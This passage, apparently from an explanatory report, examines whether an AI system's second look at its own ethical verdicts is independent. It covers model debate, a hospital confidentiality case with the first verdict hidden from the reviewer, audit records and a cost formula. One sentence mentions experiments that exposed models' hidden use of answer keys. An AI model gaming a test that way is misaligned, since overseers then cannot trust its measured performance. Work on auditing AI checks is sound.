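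Engineers have tried to reproduce the benefit with debate among language models. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and arguments, revise, and eventually vote. This can correct random errors by individual copies, but not an error that they all share. Suppose every copy fails on the same 20% of questions and each is right on 87.5% of the rest, so that each is right 70% of the time overall. If their remaining errors are unrelated, a majority vote of three copies would be right 76.6% of the time, and adding copies could not raise accuracy above 80%. Discussion could do worse than a vote if one copy states a mistake confidently and the others adopt it. Huang and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments exposed the hidden use of answer keys, also found that debate among copies of GPT-3.5 did worse on school mathematics than a majority vote over the same number of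 separate answers.

Different models may share errors too. Tao and colleagues had five models revise one another's answers, as in one round of a debate. When the models estimated film reviewers' scores, they nearly always made one another's answers worse. On the mathematics task, only the strongest, DeepSeek-R1, improved most of the others' answers. People who revised the models' answers almost never made them worse on balance, even when a model's first answer was better than their own.

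On the mathematics task, the majority answer of the five models rose from 85.1% right to 88.9% after a second pass, although four of the models' individual scores fell slightly. But DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 95.3%, so using only that model would have been more accurate than voting. On the film reviews, the error of the combined answer grew by 7%. Tao and colleagues suggest that each model's revisions drifted toward the scores it usually gives. If the models favor similar scores, voting can't correct that drift.

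### The hospital case with the verdict hidden

With these changes, the hybrid system would handle the doctor's question about the patient's sister like this:

1. The fast component returns "impermissible, 0.64", and the low confidence triggers deliberation. The system stores the verdict where the slow component can't read it.
2. The slow component first receives the criteria that the ethics board wrote for all such requests: how serious the harm is, whether disclosure would prevent it, what the patient would lose, and whether a less intrusive option exists.
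3. The system asks open factual questions in separate conversations and checks the answers against the file and medical references. A doctor asks the patient why she refused.
4. The slow component applies the criteria and concludes "permissible", provided that the doctor first offers to send a letter that doesn't name the patient.
5. The system compares the verdicts. Since they differ, it sends both arguments to a member of the ethics board, in random order and without saying which component wrote which.

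If both verdicts had been "impermissible", their agreement would have been stronger evidence than under the original design, but the improvement would be smaller if one model filled both roles and had the same blind spot in each. A doctor or a different model would be more likely to notice an error caused by that blind spot.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor can't tell from the final verdicts alone whether the second look is independent. The hospital would have to keep several records:

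- *Both verdicts for every triggered case.* The log should include the fast component's confidence and everything the slow component saw before it reached its conclusion.
- *Confirmation rates on cases with known answers.* These could be cases on which nearly everyone agrees, including versions in which one changed fact reverses the right verdict. The auditor needs separate rates for right and wrong fast verdicts.
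- *Results with the first verdict reversed.* The slow component should judge each test case after seeing "permissible", after seeing "impermissible" and after seeing no verdict. Repeating each condition would show how much its answers vary anyway.
- *Deliberations that failed to finish or reach a decision.* The system shouldn't count these as confirmations.

In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B had to reply "keep" or "change", and it corrected none of its mistakes. The system counted 1,301 decisions to keep an answer, but 432 of them were defaults, applied when the model had not explicitly chosen "keep". In another of Zhang's tests, about half of a reasoning model's first attempts reached the token limit before the reasoning finished.

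The auditor also needs enough wrong verdicts. If the slow component confirms 20 of 50 wrong verdicts, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. Cases with agreed answers are likely to be easier than the ones that trigger deliberation, so the measured rates may overstate how well the slow component performs. The reversal test doesn't need agreed answers, so the auditor can run it on the difficult cases too.

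### The price of a better check

Independent checks require more computation because the system has to answer several questions separately, though it can do so at the same time. They can also take more of people's time. In the opening example, two looks with unrelated errors disagreed in 420 of 1,000 cases, compared with 120 for looks with mostly shared errors. If the ethics board has to settle every disagreement, it will have more than three times as many cases to settle under the more informative system.

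A second look also overturns some sound intuitions, even when it raises overall accuracy. In Zhang's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B improved its accuracy on school mathematics by 25.5 percentage points when it reviewed its answers, but it changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. A reviewer told to look for faults may also overcorrect, like the people who rejected their own good arguments.

Zhang weighs these costs with a formula that amounts to

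net benefit = share of cases corrected − λ × share of cases spoiled − cost of computation

where λ is how bad it is to spoil a right verdict compared with how good it is to correct a wrong one. Setting λ to 1 treats them as equal, but the hospital may not. If a wrong verdict leads the doctor to reveal the secret, nobody can take it back. If a wrong verdict leads her to keep silent, the hospital can reconsider later, unless the sister's disease has become untreatable by then.

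Out of 1,000 verdicts, the working check described earlier corrected 180 wrong ones and spoiled 70 right ones. Ignoring computation, the check is worth running only if λ, how many times as bad it is to spoil a right verdict as it is good to correct a wrong one, is below about 2.6. If the hospital puts λ at 3, it should keep the fast verdict or send the case straight to a person.
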